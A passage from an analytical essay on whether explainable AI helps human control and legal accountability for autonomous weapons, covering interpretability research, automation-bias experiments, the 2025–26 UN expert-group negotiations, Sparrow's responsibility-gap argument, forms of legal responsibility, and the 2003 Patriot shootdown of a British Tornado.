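The choice between the two munitions assumes that the explainable one is less accurate. Kwik and van Engers think making a model explainable inevitably reduces its performance somewhat, while Sullivan doubts that opaque models always perform better. Researchers also disagree about this, according to *Improving Explanations* (2026), partly because they have no objective way to measure how interpretable a model is.

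The best evidence against a trade-off comes from data in tables, such as records of loan applicants. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off for such data. They focused on *generalised additive models*, which work out a separate effect for each feature and add them together. People can plot each effect as a curve to see, for example, how much a higher income raises a credit score.

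*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that some of them are likely to be simple. It cites Hoadley, a credit-scoring specialist whose additive models did better than black boxes, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports less encouraging results. A black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an additive model. The difference is small but real, and the paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations added afterwards works well.

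Interpretable models can also take more time and effort to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that matching a black box's accuracy takes a lot of expert work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very simple models took much longer to train. They compared these methods only with one another, so their results do not show whether black boxes are more accurate. A defence ministry can probably take on the extra work more easily than most organisations.

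Weapons mostly rely on images and other sensor data, where the gap may be larger. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts a larger gap for data with very many variables and for subtle pattern recognition. A *concept bottleneck model* is one way to make image software more interpretable. It first scores an image for concepts that people understand, such as "long tubes" or "truck cab", and then uses only those scores to choose a label.

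Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared such models with opaque classifiers built on the same image-processing networks:

| Images | Image-processing network | Concept model | Opaque classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 kinds of place | Older | 35.4% correct | 47.3% correct |
| 100 kinds of object | Older | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| 100 kinds of object | Best tested | 96.1% | 96.6% |

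The gap on the object photographs nearly vanished with the best network and well-chosen software for scoring the concepts. If the same were true of military images, the choice between 1 and 3 per cent might rarely arise. But these were ordinary photographs, and the results for places show that the gap can be large when the task is hard.

Tapli and colleagues also found that some models of this type are interpretable in name only. One design scored over 85 per cent even after the researchers replaced its concepts with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. This can happen because, if the model multiplies by a matrix *A* to get from image to concepts and by a matrix *B* to get from concepts to label, the result is the same as multiplying once by *BA*. The model can then learn the *BA* it needs regardless of what the concepts are called. When the researchers added a step that prevented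 this shortcut, replacing the concepts with irrelevant ones cut accuracy on the object photographs by about 25 percentage points.

An army could therefore buy a classifier that lists "launch tubes" as the reason for its choice when the concept had no real role in it. Even a properly built concept model would not show why it mistook drainage pipes for launch tubes, because a neural network still does the recognising. The hybrid with written legal tests has the same limit.

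Another approach is to use an interpretable model for simple cases and a black box for hard ones. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), the interpretable model also decides which cases to send to the black box, so people can see why it sent them. Sending more cases makes the whole system more accurate but less interpretable. For a weapon, it may be better to fly on when the interpretable model cannot decide, or to ask a person if the weapon has a link. It would miss more launchers, but no strike would depend on the black box.

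### Where the sides part

Sullivan, Wood, and Kwik and van Engers would probably all agree that engineers should study what a classifier responds to and that commanders should know when it fails. They disagree more about what a commander's reasonable judgement has to cover. If it covers the decision to launch, thorough testing can support it, and Wood is largely right. No amount of testing is enough if the judgement has to cover the reasons for striking each particular object, but an explainable autonomous weapon would fail that standard too, because nobody can explain the choice of a lorry before the weapon has found it. Read that way, Sullivan's argument is an objection to letting weapons select targets at all, which making them explainable would not answer.

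The disagreement about testing is partly factual. Wood expects that responsible developers can make a system behave predictably across a wide range of situations. Kwik and van Engers are more worried that real surroundings will differ from the training data. Armed forces could gather evidence by comparing error rates in tests with those in the field, though they would have to find out what their strikes had hit. The answer will probably depend on the setting, because tests can represent a stretch of open sea fairly well but a farm road during a war is much harder to represent.

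Even perfect tests would leave a moral disagreement. Suppose the opaque munition made 10 mistakes per thousand strikes and the explainable one made 30, with no clusters of errors and no unexpected failures. Someone who cared only about lives would choose the opaque munition, but someone who thinks victims are owed the reason they were hit would have to decide how many more victims to accept in order to provide it. Twenty more mistakes per thousand strikes seems too many, at least when investigators can still establish who launched the opaque munition, on what evidence and with what precautions.

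## What explanation adds to human control

Nobody picked out the lorry, but people had some control over the munition that hit it. The commander decided where it would search and for how long. An officer with a video link could have called off the attack, and after the strike the army could have stopped launching that model. An analysis of why the lorry scored 0.93 comes too late for the commander and the officer, who need other kinds of explanation before the strike.

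### Before activation

The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, GGE on LAWS, lists four things users can limit in advance: the types of target, how long the weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it may carry out on its own.

Limits on time and area reduce the number of civilian objects the weapon encounters. Suppose 60 lorries an hour use the farm road, the munition searches for half an hour, and one lorry in a hundred would score above the threshold. If the munition scans all 30 lorries and finds no launcher first, the chance that at least one lorry triggers an attack is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. A ten-minute search lowers the chance to about 10 per cent. Redrawing the boundary to exclude the road lowers it almost to zero.

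A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage but does not make the first attack more likely to be right. The munition destroys itself when it strikes, so the limit is the number the commander launches.

To set these limits sensibly, the commander has to know roughly how much traffic there is and how often the software mistakes it for launchers. The tighter the limits, the less the commander has to understand about the classifier. For example, if the search area excludes the road, it hardly matters how the software reacts to drainage pipes.

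Limiting the type of target is harder, because the words in the order and the category in the software can differ. The commander uses "rocket launcher" to mean a vehicle that fires rockets, but the classifier's category includes anything that scores highly, such as some lorries loaded with pipes. The commander therefore needs a general explanation of that category before launch. An explanation of a particular lorry's score comes too late to help set the limits, because nobody had seen that lorry when the commander set them.

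### During operation

The same draft would have states ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself. To use an abort command well, an operator must know what the weapon is about to hit, how much time is left and whether the command will get through.

The operator may have very little time to intervene. If the munition takes 20 seconds to dive, its video arrives two seconds late, and it cannot pull out during the last five seconds, the operator has 13 seconds to notice the pipes and act. An operator watching four munitions dive at once has about three seconds for each.

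An explanation written after a strike cannot stop that strike. Explanations of failures in earlier tests could help if trainers turned them into something an operator can check at a glance, such as whether the tubes on a truck are fixed to it or carried as cargo.

If the enemy jams the link, the operator loses all control and the munition follows its settings. A commander who is relying on the operator to catch mistakes therefore needs to know before launch whether the munition will abort or continue the attack.

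### Across uses

Between strikes, people can raise the threshold, retrain the classifier, restrict when the force uses the weapon, or withdraw it. Explanations produced after a strike are most useful here, because other copies of the munition run the same software and may make the same mistake.

Explaining a strike is still not enough to tell the army what to change. Suppose the analysis shows that sun-warmed pipes pushed the lorry's score over the threshold. The army could raise the threshold to 0.95, stop launching around midday or stop using the munition. To choose, it needs to know how many lorries with such loads are on the roads, and how many real launchers score between 0.90 and 0.95 and would escape under the higher threshold. It can't get either number from one explained strike. The explained strikes are also a skewed sample, because when the munition flies past a launcher, there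 is no strike to investigate.

An officer who suspects a fault has good reason to suspend launches at once, without waiting for engineers to explain the cause. The explanation matters more for deciding when to resume. If engineers retrain the classifier in the meantime, they have to repeat the tests, because the old explanation describes software that the army no longer uses.

### Tracking and tracing

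Diplomats and campaigners had been calling for *meaningful human control* for several years without agreeing on what it meant. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an analysis. They argue that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack but may control very little. They propose two conditions, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility.

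The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The system need not understand those reasons, but its behaviour has to change when they change. The commander has reason to destroy launchers and to spare lorries, so a munition that tracks those reasons will attack a launcher and pass over a lorry, even if both carry long warm tubes.

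A single correct strike, or a heat map of one image, is therefore weak evidence of tracking. To establish tracking, investigators would have to compare how the munition responds to many cases, such as a launcher, a launcher whose crew is surrendering, a lorry loaded with pipes and the same lorry loaded with timber.

Tracking is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. The commander may want a quick strike when the law requires checking the target again. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged reasons on a scale from an operator's immediate intentions to the more distant norms of a society. This makes it easier to describe a munition that follows the commander's order closely but complies poorly with the law, though someone still has to decide which reasons should prevail. The tracking condition also doesn't specify how reliably a weapon must respond to the right reasons, and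 neither weapons nor soldiers do so every time.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. In Fischer and Ravizza's standard example, a drunk driver can no longer control the car, but we can trace the crash back to the decision to drink, which the driver did control.

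For the lorry, this requires an account of who knew what before launch, because explaining the score to the commander a month later does not change what the commander understood on the day. Suppose an engineer knew that warm parallel tubes raised the score, and the commander knew that lorries carried pipes along that road. If nobody had put the two facts together, it may not be possible to trace the outcome to anyone who understood the danger. But if the engineer's finding was in the commander's manual, the commander was at least in a position to understand it. The account should therefore include the manuals, briefings and training each person received.

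A weapon can be easy to explain and still fail the tracking condition. The soldier who lays a mine may know exactly how it works, but the mine responds to a child's weight just as it does to a soldier's. A very accurate classifier might come much closer to meeting the tracking condition, yet fail the tracing condition because nobody understands its weaknesses well enough. Explanation provides evidence about tracking and knowledge needed for tracing, but it is not enough to ensure control.

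### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Supervision works only if operators notice when the machine is wrong, and experiments suggest they may not. *Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine when other evidence should raise doubts.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, described as either highly competent or less so, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge deferred to it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The description of the adviser's competence and the difficulty of the task also mattered.

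The researchers measured what people already knew about AI rather than teaching them, so the study cannot show that a short course on AI is worse than none. The participants were also members of the public. Nobody explained the AI's suggestions to them, so the study is about deference in general and does not show whether explanations would have reduced it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to the munition's, in which participants operated a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as friend or enemy, then had to remember how a particular picture had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They could not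 look at the marked picture again, so deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it may seem. An operator with a blurred video feed may be in a similar position.

Other researchers have tested explanations directly, mostly outside the military:

- **Flat prices.** Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model combined its inputs. If the model was simple, this helped them predict its output, but it also made them worse at noticing a large mistake, such as an inflated price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload.
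- **Reviews and law-school questions.** Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) paired people with an AI of similar accuracy. Explanations made people more likely to accept its answers whether they were right or wrong, and did not make the pairs more accurate than simply showing the AI's confidence did.
- **Chest X-rays.** Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with X-rays. Clinicians working alone were right 73 per cent of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps.

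The X-ray study is probably the most relevant, because the participants were professionals and the explanations were of a kind armed forces might use. The biased model's heat maps highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, a clue that something was wrong. Even so, the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be chance.

Some explanations do help. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice much easier to check. In a hard maze, for example, following a highlighted route to see whether it crosses a wall takes far less effort than solving the maze. This could also account for the poor results elsewhere, since busy people have little reason to check an explanation if doing so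 takes as much work as solving the original problem.

A heat map of the lorry might fail this test and even make the operator more confident in the mistake, because it would highlight the tubes, just as a heat map of a real launcher would. An enlarged picture of the tubes beside a picture of a real launcher would be easier to check. So would a warning that the object differs from anything in the training images, if the software can detect that reliably.

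In a study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that measures such as making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an armed force that chose its displays by asking operators which they preferred might choose badly. Making operators decide first also takes time, which they may not have once a munition is diving.

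Taken together, the experiments do not support a general claim that explanations improve supervision. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone, and that adding explanations made no clear difference. Results depend on the task, however, and explanations did improve people's use of an AI planner in the Melbourne experiments. An armed force could test whether explanations help with its own weapon by planting mistakes in simulated missions and measuring how many its operators catch with and without the explanations. Because an operator who aborts every strike would catch every mistake, the test should also count the correct strikes that operators call off.

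### How the UN text changed

The UN experts argued about explanation for much the same reason, as part of a larger argument about what human control requires, and the wording changed several times.

| Text | What it required |
|---|---|
| An earlier draft | Effects that are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the weapon's users |
| December 2025 | Effects that users can adequately anticipate and control; none of the four terms |
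| June and July 2026 | The four terms again, in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft |
| Chair's August suggestions | The four terms without "adequately", and predictable effects as well as operation |
| Revised draft, 3 September | The disputed terms, with clarifications |
| Adopted report, 4 September | That people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances; none of the four terms |

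The December draft kept much of the idea of predictability but dropped traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch asked for the earlier wording back, arguing that human control is not meaningful without those characteristics. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, suggested that the terms could instead go into a paragraph about understanding the weapon's effects. When the terms returned to the text, the ICRC urged states to keep them. It argued that paragraph 39(c), together with a ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

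Pakistan made the fullest case for the four terms on 2 September, according to the transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). It argued that people have to judge beforehand whether an attack will comply with the law, and that they can do so only if they can anticipate the system's behaviour (predictability) and the system behaves that way consistently (reliability). The draft also required individual accountability and effective investigations, which Pakistan thought impossible without traceability and explainability. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama also wanted to keep the terms.

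Russia objected, with some reason, that it did not know what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them, though it offered to help define them. The next day, the University of Nottingham's delegation proposed definitions, including one of explainability as understanding a system's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions. A munition might meet that definition through thorough testing, even if nobody could say why it scored a particular lorry 0.93. Britain's delegation wanted the text to mention only explainability, because it thought traceability was so similar. Dropping traceability would have been a mistake, because investigators need records even of a strike they cannot explain.

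Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Australia, Singapore and Japan sensibly proposed addressing Türkiye's concern by restoring "adequately" or "sufficiently". The chair had removed "adequate" because some delegations found it ambiguous, but without a qualifier the requirement looked stricter than its supporters intended.

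In a second United Nations transcript, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested a way around the deadlock. They proposed spreading the substance of the four terms through the text instead of listing them as labels. They pointed out that the ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate already covered predictability. Traceability was the least well covered, so they proposed adding that states should keep records such as operational logs.

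### What survived

On the morning of 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft that still contained the disputed terms and explained what they required in that context, according to the United Nations transcript. Switzerland warned that further substantive deletions could upset the balance of the text. The report that the group adopted by consensus the following night did not contain the terms.

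한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, compared the adopted report with the June draft and found that the adopted report contained none of the four terms. The adopted report also dropped the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and the limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The Utrecht fallback therefore failed for predictability, because the ban was the paragraph meant to preserve it. The United States had opposed the ban as duplicating other paragraphs. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. Austria replied that the ban fully reflected existing law and that no delegation had objected to it before.

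According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This general requirement suits control before activation fairly well, since a commander who understands the likely effects can set limits. It helps much less between strikes, when people need records and causal explanations.

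The report also requires "control and human judgment", where the June draft had "human judgement and control". The order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". 한겨레21 reports that Portugal and Pakistan were among those who preferred the older phrase. Pakistan had earlier defined judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable, and control as the power to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Another United Nations transcript shows that, hours before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that the new phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Türkiye added that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data.

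Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also expressed disappointment, but considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The Review Conference in November did not authorise those negotiations. It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether that instrument will be binding. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

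The group can therefore return to the four terms, though repeating the list would probably revive the same objections. Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarises a paper in which Rain Liivoja recommends that any future instrument state what predictability requires instead of leaving the term undefined. Liivoja also notes that armed forces value being unpredictable to their enemies. A well-drafted rule could allow for this by specifying who must be able to predict the weapon's behaviour. For the munition, such a rule might require that before launch the commander can name the civilian vehicles most likely to trigger it and show how the chosen limits keep it from encountering them.

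## What explanation adds to accountability after a wrongful strike

If all the records of the lorry strike survived, the stored frames gave 0.93 again, and tests with other loads proved that the sun-warmed pipes made the difference, the investigators would know why the munition hit the lorry. They would still not know whether anyone should be held responsible for it. Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

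### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew that they wanted to surrender and killed them anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. In outline, Sparrow's argument is:

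1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can justly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because the order to launch influences the machine's choices but does not determine them.
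4. The machine cannot, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and nobody can make a machine suffer in the way that punishment requires.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to fight with such weapons.

Philosophers call this the *responsibility gap*. Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the people killed. Someone must at least be answerable for the decision to kill them, and their relatives are entitled to know who that is and what the reasons were. The premise allows for occasional accidents that are nobody's fault.

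Sparrow's argument is about machines with something like beliefs and aims of their own. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, where whoever orders the firing takes on the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The munition that hit the lorry is probably closer to artillery than to the imagined aircraft, since its software did not change after launch. But unlike a shell, it picks its target, and a commander may understand its errors much less well than a gunner understands the scatter of shells.

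### Replies to Sparrow

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the first premise. They share Sparrow's general approach to just war but think the fair distribution of risk matters more than responsibility. Their view has some force, since a weapon that killed far fewer civilians would be hard to condemn solely because nobody was at fault for its rare mistakes.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against looking for a single culprit. Armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command, and Schulzke would do the same for autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance, like signing a "blank check". Sparrow objected that blaming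 the commander is unfair. Consent makes it less unfair, but consent is meaningful only if the person giving it understands what the weapon might do, which requires a good explanation before launch.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that this view is incoherent because it treats the machine as making real decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow would answer that child soldiers do the same, since they make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to take the blame. The comparison also suggests how the law could still hold someone responsible. Recruiting children under 15 is itself a war crime, so the law does not need to decide who is to blame for each shot a child fires. Similarly, it could hold a commander responsible for launching a weapon that nobody understood well enough, whatever the weapon then did.

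### Which premises an account can defeat

The second and third premises depend on what people could foresee and control, so the facts of a particular strike can show them to be false. The evidence needed is much the same as for the tracing condition, such as a test report on pipe loads that the programmers or the commander had seen before the launch. Sparrow already makes an exception for negligent programmers, and investigators would use a good account to find out whether it applies.

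No explanation of a strike can refute the first premise, which is a moral claim, or the fourth, which is about what machines are. An explanation can also confirm the responsibility gap by showing that everyone involved took reasonable care. In Sparrow's own example, the machine had reasons for killing the soldiers, and he suggests what they might have been, but they do not help us decide whom to put on trial. Knowing what the machine responded to therefore helps only when we can connect it to something a person knew or should have found out.

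### Three forms of legal responsibility

Lawyers are generally less worried about a gap than Sparrow is. *Accountability*, a chapter in a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, rejects the idea outright. Hitoshi Nasu also rejects it in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), because he holds that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use. But a commander can be accountable for a weapon without being guilty of a crime, because the law has different tests for different kinds of responsibility.

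| Form | Who answers | What a court must find about knowledge or intent | Most useful parts of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Nothing in general, though some rules require reasonable care | Tests, legal review, training, precautions available that day |
| Individual criminal responsibility | A person who committed or contributed to a war crime | Intent or, under some rules, recklessness | That person's briefings, messages, warnings and decisions |
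| Command responsibility | A superior | That the superior knew, or should have known, of subordinates' crimes | Reports the superior received, and the response to them |

**State responsibility** requires a breach of an international obligation and conduct that counts as the state's own. SIPRI (2022) explains in a report on human responsibility for these weapons that nobody has to identify a guilty individual. The state must stop the breach, make full reparation and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. State responsibility suits the lorry case well because the many people whose decisions led to the strike all worked for, or were hired by, the same state.

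Proving a breach is difficult. The rule against making civilians "the object of attack" may cover only deliberate attacks, in which case an honest mistake would not violate it. Recklessness about whether a target is civilian could still make an attack indiscriminate. The United States has said that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland has said that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when a malfunction causes them. SIPRI suggests that engineers could list possible failures during development and classify each as an accident or an error. Their labels could not settle the legal question, but a dated list would be good evidence of what the state knew before the strike.

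Some experts would judge the precautions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available. That test depends less on the fact that the pipes raised the score than on whether proper testing would have revealed it. Even if the strike was an excusable mistake, the state may have broken a separate duty, such as the duty to review the weapon or train its users. SIPRI warns that nobody has agreed clear measures of when a state has failed in these duties.

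Individual criminal responsibility is much harder to establish. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. In 2003, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal read that word to include recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires the attacker to have intentionally directed the attack at civilians, but does not require that anyone be hurt. In general, it treats people as intending a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

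In the earlier example of a half-hour search above the farm road, the munition had a 26 per cent chance of attacking a lorry. A commander who knew this figure and launched anyway might be reckless, but probably did not intend to attack civilians in the Rome Statute's sense. A commander who had never seen the figure was at most negligent. The main evidence is therefore what the commander had read, heard and said before the launch. An analysis of the classifier would support the prosecution only if there was proof that its findings had reached the commander.

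SIPRI also expects the "black box" problem to make it harder to prove that an attack caused particular deaths. This seems overstated for a case like the lorry, where the physical cause of death is obvious. The opaque software hides why the munition chose that lorry, which matters more for deciding whether anyone could have foreseen the strike than for proving what caused the deaths.

If an operator saw the pipes on the screen and did nothing, it is also unsettled whether failing to stop the attack counts as committing the crime. Investigators would need to know what the screen displayed and when, and whether an abort command could still have worked.

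**Command responsibility** applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under their effective control. Despite its name, it does not cover the officer who orders a launch, who would answer as a direct participant. The Rome Statute covers military commanders who knew, or should have known, about the crimes. Additional Protocol I refers to superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that crimes were being committed or were going to be. A munition is not a subordinate, because a machine cannot commit a crime. If no person under the superior committed one, the doctrine does not apply, however much harm the munition causes.

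An explanation of one strike can affect criminal liability for the next. Once engineers have told the brigade commander about the pipes, another launch over the same road at noon looks much more like recklessness. The officer who orders it may be committing a crime, and a superior who learns of it and does nothing may be liable too. Technical explanations may help criminal accountability most in this way, but the risk of liability also gives officers a reason not to ask for them. The "should have known" standard reduces that incentive for superiors. Rules that require a technical analysis after every suspected mistake would reduce it for everyone.

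### How responsibility spreads

At least four people made decisions that led to the lorry strike. An engineer built the target profile without enough examples of lorries carrying pipes. A programme officer approved a threshold of 0.90, a planner included the road in the search area, and a commander activated the munition at midday, when the pipes were hot.

If the engineer had added those examples, the classifier might have learned the difference. A threshold of 0.95 would have saved the driver, and so would a boundary that left out the road. Waiting until evening might have let the pipes cool enough to lower the score. The strike would probably not have happened if any one of the four had decided differently, so asking whose decision caused it does not tell investigators whom to blame.

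Investigators have to compare each decision with what the person who made it could reasonably have been expected to know. The engineer may have lacked infrared images of pipe lorries but still have had a duty to report that lorries were poorly covered. The programme officer may have chosen 0.90 for use in open desert. The planner may have believed that the road was closed. The commander's manual may have given an overall accuracy figure without mentioning hot cargo.

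If all of that is true, each of them could have an excuse, even though the army as a whole had enough information to avoid the strike. A criminal court cannot convict the commander by combining what the engineer knew with what the planner knew. State responsibility handles the case better, because the state answers for what all its agents did and failed to do. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* gives a similar reason for taking state responsibility seriously: states are the main structures within which people develop, regulate and deploy military AI. If the engineer worked for a private contractor, the state might deny that the engineer's conduct was its own, but its officers still chose to buy and use the product.

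An explanation can leave fewer excuses if the army assigns duties beforehand. For example, the programme officer might have to state the conditions under which the threshold is valid, and the planner might have to confirm that the search area meets them. Investigators could then look for the person who skipped a check. Users can hardly do those checks without some understanding of the weapon. According to Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, states seem to agree that users need some knowledge of how a system works and will interact with its surroundings, but not on how much knowledge they need.

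### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches and to bring them before their own courts or hand them over to another state. Under customary law, states must also investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. A post on the ICRC's blog (2023), by the same researchers as the SIPRI report, called the superficial treatment of accountability rules a major gap in the debate on autonomous weapons.

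The duties begin only when someone suspects that a strike was wrongful, which may never happen. If the munition reports "launcher destroyed" and nobody visits the road, the army will count the strike on the lorry as a success. It would therefore make sense to routinely check a sample of strikes using images taken afterwards, and to open an inquiry whenever the wreck does not match the target category.

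Investigators cannot know at the start whether they are looking at a crime, a breach by the state or an accident, so they should preserve evidence as if it might be a crime. That means freezing the software before engineers update it and separating the people who will have to give evidence. Investigators also need engineers who can rerun the classifier but did not build it. The 2019 guidelines from the ICRC and the Geneva Academy recommend recording military operations where feasible and securing evidence at the scene. An army has to start recording before there is an allegation, because it cannot record the strike afterwards.

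### The Tornado over Kuwait

A good official inquiry can explain a great deal when the software's rules are readable. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

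The Patriot's radar was tracking the Tornado as it began its descent. The system displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The attack was not fully autonomous, because people made the final decision, but they relied on the machine to identify the target.

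The board identified eight contributory factors:

- **Classification criteria.** The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were therefore very broad. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.
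- **Rules of engagement.** These were not robust enough to stop the crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- **Firing doctrine and training.** Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
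- **Autonomous operation.** Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working on its own. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace.
- **The battery's IFF procedures.** The equipment for encrypted queries worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
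- **The Tornado's IFF.** It had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered a query at any point in the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- **Routing and airspace control.** The planned route did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were. A procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.
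- **Instructions.** The guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading.

The board could explain the machine's part because people had written the criteria. It could compare the Tornado's flight profile with those criteria, conclude that they were too broad, and say that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the engagement. A learned classifier would have had no written criteria, so investigators would have had to rely on tests like those on the lorry.

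But even with an opaque classifier, the other seven factors would have been nearly as easy to explain. They concern training, codes, radios, routes and a faulty power supply, and the board learned about them from the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witnesses from both countries. The classifier would have hidden one important part of what happened, but the army would still have had a duty to explain the rest.

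The American account was shorter. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. Its investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and found no negligence. This account is compatible with the British findings, but on its own it would support repairing the aircraft without changing the Patriot's criteria.

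The published British summary does not name anyone who chose the broad criteria or decided to operate without the missing codes. Its recommendations are about prevention, such as checking IFF after take-off and making the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. Accident inquiries often work this way because people speak more freely when they do not face punishment. The airmen's families learned in some detail what went wrong, which most families do not, but they did not learn who should be held accountable.

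### The Kargu-2 in Libya

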